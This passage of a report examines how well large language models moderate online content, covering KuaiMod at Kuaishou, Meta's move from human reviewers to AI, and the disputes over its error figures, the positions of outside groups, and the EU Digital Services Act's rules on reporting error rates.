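The offline test can't show this either, because its 50,000 videos all came from the filter's output. Suppose a set of new videos includes 5,000 violations, and the filter sends 4,000 of them to the MLLM. If the MLLM catches 85% of those, its recall on the filter's output is 0.85, but the whole system catches only 3,400 of the 5,000, a recall of 0.68.

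Somebody has to check discarded videos to find the other 1,000 violations. The sample has to be large, because 1,000 randomly chosen discarded videos would contain only about one violation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can miss violations. It is presumably most likely to miss new kinds of harm, since it selects videos that resemble known cases.

#### User reports as the filter

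*VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a live test of KuaiMod, the moderation system of Kuaishou, another Chinese video platform. The model checked videos that had more than five user reports, and the platform stopped promoting those the model judged to be violations. User reports fell by 24% in one of Kuaishou's apps and 19% in another, while the time people spent in the apps hardly changed.

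A fall in reports is good evidence that users saw fewer videos they objected to, but Kuaishou could also have reduced reports by no longer promoting any video with more than five reports. To show that the model identified the right videos, the researchers would need to state how many harmless videos it demoted.

KuaiMod's offline score doesn't fill that gap. On 1,000 videos, its accuracy was 0.924, compared with 0.762 for GPT-4o, which had no training on Kuaishou's videos. Lu and colleagues took the violating videos from those with many reports, many dislikes or mostly negative comments, and the harmless ones from a list of high-quality videos that nobody had reported. KuaiMod reads users' comments, so it may have got some answers right by detecting that viewers were annoyed. That wouldn't help much in the live system, where every video the model checks has drawn complaints.

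Kuaishou's deployment of KuaiMod shows that a fairly small MLLM can handle a platform's volume. The model has about seven billion parameters and checks around 600,000 videos a day on 48 graphics cards. Kuaishou can also update it daily with a few hundred new cases.

#### The model ranks and people decide

When people make the final decision, as in the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, how well the model ranks posts matters more than where its cut-off is set. If moderators can read 10,000 posts a day, the tester should count the violations among the 10,000 posts the model ranks highest.

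Models can also prepare cases for human moderators. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes using language models to summarise evidence and justify a decision by citing the policy. This could save time, but a moderator who reads a persuasive justification may accept it without checking it.

To check whether moderators are copying a model's mistakes, a platform can show the model's answer to a random half of them and compare both halves' decisions with independent labels. If the moderators who see the answer repeat most of the model's mistakes, human review is adding little protection.

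#### The model handles appeals

A model's accuracy on ordinary posts is a poor guide to how well it would handle appeals. If a platform uses the same model to moderate posts and review appeals, the model has already misjudged every wrongly removed post that it sees on appeal. Given the same information, it will probably make the same mistake again.

An appeal may contain new information, such as a user's explanation that they quoted an insult to condemn it. Abusive users can write such explanations too, so the test set should contain disputed removals with both honest and dishonest explanations. The people who label these cases shouldn't see the original decision.

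### Meta's move to language models

Meta's change is the most important case because of its scale, but outsiders have little data to judge it by. The company had already said in May 2025 that language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WYSU (2025), an American public radio station.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside companies for moderation. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools are built on large language models. Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* notes that Meta employs thousands of contractors and did not say how many would lose their jobs.

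The announcement promised to use each system only once it consistently did better than existing methods, and gave these results from early tests:

- The systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes.
- They stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.
- User reports of the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%.
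- Views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%.

None of these results is about hate speech, memes or misinformation. Meta also said that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with its earlier coverage of about 80 languages, but this claim doesn't include an error rate for any language. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

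#### Half of human review requests

The report that language models had replaced about 50% of Meta's human review requests, and could replace over 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026, came from the Financial Times in June. A Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes it to four people with knowledge of the plans and adds that people still usually handled appeals. (The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places the 50% in 2025, but this seems less likely, since Meta was still describing early tests in March 2026.)

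Half of human review requests isn't half of all moderation decisions, because Meta's older automated systems already handled many posts without human review.

Meta disputed that the purpose was to save money. It said in its tests, language models made 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules and found 10% more violations. But one insider told the Financial Times that the models were removing or hiding harmless posts, and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout. Heise also reported internal criticism that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected that criticism.

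The criticism was stronger by November, when employees spoke to The Guardian. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their account. They said the systems often wrongly removed posts and had trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Users found it harder to get mistakes corrected, and some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff.

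Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional and said its "latest tests" showed 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations detected. It had cited the same figures in June, when it had only recently told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark, so it is unclear which model the figures describe.

#### Both accounts could be true

Meta's figures are averages, so they are compatible with worse moderation in some languages. Suppose human reviewers make 900 mistakes on English posts and 100 on Amharic ones, and a model makes 750 and 120 on the same posts. The total falls from 1,000 to 870, which is 13% fewer, although mistakes on Amharic posts rise by 20%. (These numbers are invented.)

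The employees' account has its own limits because they are anonymous, their colleagues' jobs are at stake, and staff who deal with complaints see many mistakes but not how many decisions were right. It is good evidence that wrongful removals happen, but it can't show whether they have become more common.

The announcement and Meta's later statements don't include the information needed to settle this. Meta doesn't say how many posts it tested, how it chose them, or how often people and models were wrong in absolute terms. It also doesn't break down the 13% by language or policy, define a mistake, or say who decided that one had occurred. Who decided matters because, according to heise, Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If similar reviewers also set the reference labels, the models would have an advantage over contractors who had never seen those decisions.

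#### The published error rate

Meta publishes one overall error figure. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The figure is low partly because it is a percentage of all content, most of which nobody would consider removing.

A platform with 200 billion posts might remove 400 million, 160 million of them wrongly. Its wrongful removals would be only 0.08% of all posts but 40% of the posts it removed. The 40% figure matters more for judging the moderation system, and it can't be calculated from the 0.08% figure alone.

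The figure also covers the second half of 2025, before most of the change. Later reports may be hard to compare with it, because Meta is starting to use AI to measure how common violations are. Changes in measurement can affect the results considerably. In the same report, the measured rate of nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the apparent rise to changes in how it trains reviewers and organises their work. If similar models both enforce the rules and measure the violations that remain, the statistics won't include violations that both miss.

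### What outside groups ask for

The Oversight Board responded to the March announcement within days. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. They asked Meta to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), showing how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also want independent oversight and regular audits of actual performance.

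Publishing results by culture would directly address the employees' main complaint. An average across cultures can't, because models performed so differently on memes in different languages.

In October 2026, the Oversight Board began preparing guidance for the whole industry and asked for public comments. Its questions include how models compare with existing systems, when a model should pass a case to a person, and how to test and audit these systems. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may be able to check claims that other outsiders can't. It has not yet made recommendations.

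CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, is mainly concerned about hate that platforms miss. In its comment to the Board, CyberWell (2026) describes an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. Its text pairs the number six million with a juice-box emoji, which stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. CyberWell wants the design, testing and human oversight of these systems to take account of such coded language, and of jokes and disclaimers that disguise hate.

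Most tests so far leave out two further problems. Hate can appear in comments, usernames and audio as well as in posts, and platforms may treat accounts with large followings differently. A tester could examine the second problem by showing a model identical posts with randomly assigned follower counts, as Davidson did with authors' apparent race.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, puts more emphasis on openness and appeals. In *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, York and McSherry (2026) recall that EFF called in 2020 for automated moderation to be highly transparent and easy to appeal. They now accept that it is permanent and argue that accountability has to keep pace. The second part of their essay opens with an error rate for Meta's software for detecting terrorist content, which the public learned from documents leaked by the whistleblower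 Frances Haugen rather than from a company report.

These demands conflict when a platform sets its threshold, because catching more coded hate usually means removing more harmless jokes. But all three groups need separate error rates for wrongful removals and misses.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms, except small ones, to report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires the largest platforms, which include Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, to report every six months. They must also break down the accuracy indicators by official EU language and state how many human moderators they have for each.

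Researchers already use figures on moderator staffing. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) studied France, Italy and Sweden, whose languages have high, medium and low numbers of TikTok moderators, respectively.

The error rates are harder to use, because the Act itself doesn't say how to calculate them. Suppose software removes a million posts, 50,000 authors appeal, and the platform restores 20,000 posts. The platform could report an error rate of 2%, as a share of removals, or 40%, as a share of appeals. Many people whose posts are wrongly removed never appeal, so neither figure is the true error rate, and neither counts the violations that the software missed.

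The duty to report by language covers only the EU's official languages, so platforms don't have to report figures for Arabic, Hindi or Amharic. Article 15 also doesn't require platforms to compare software with human moderators, so a company can comply without showing that its models do better than the people they replace.

The Act also limits the use of models for appeals. Under Article 20, platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone and must have qualified staff supervise the decisions. A platform can still let a model prepare the case, so it is important to test whether the staff ever overrule the model.
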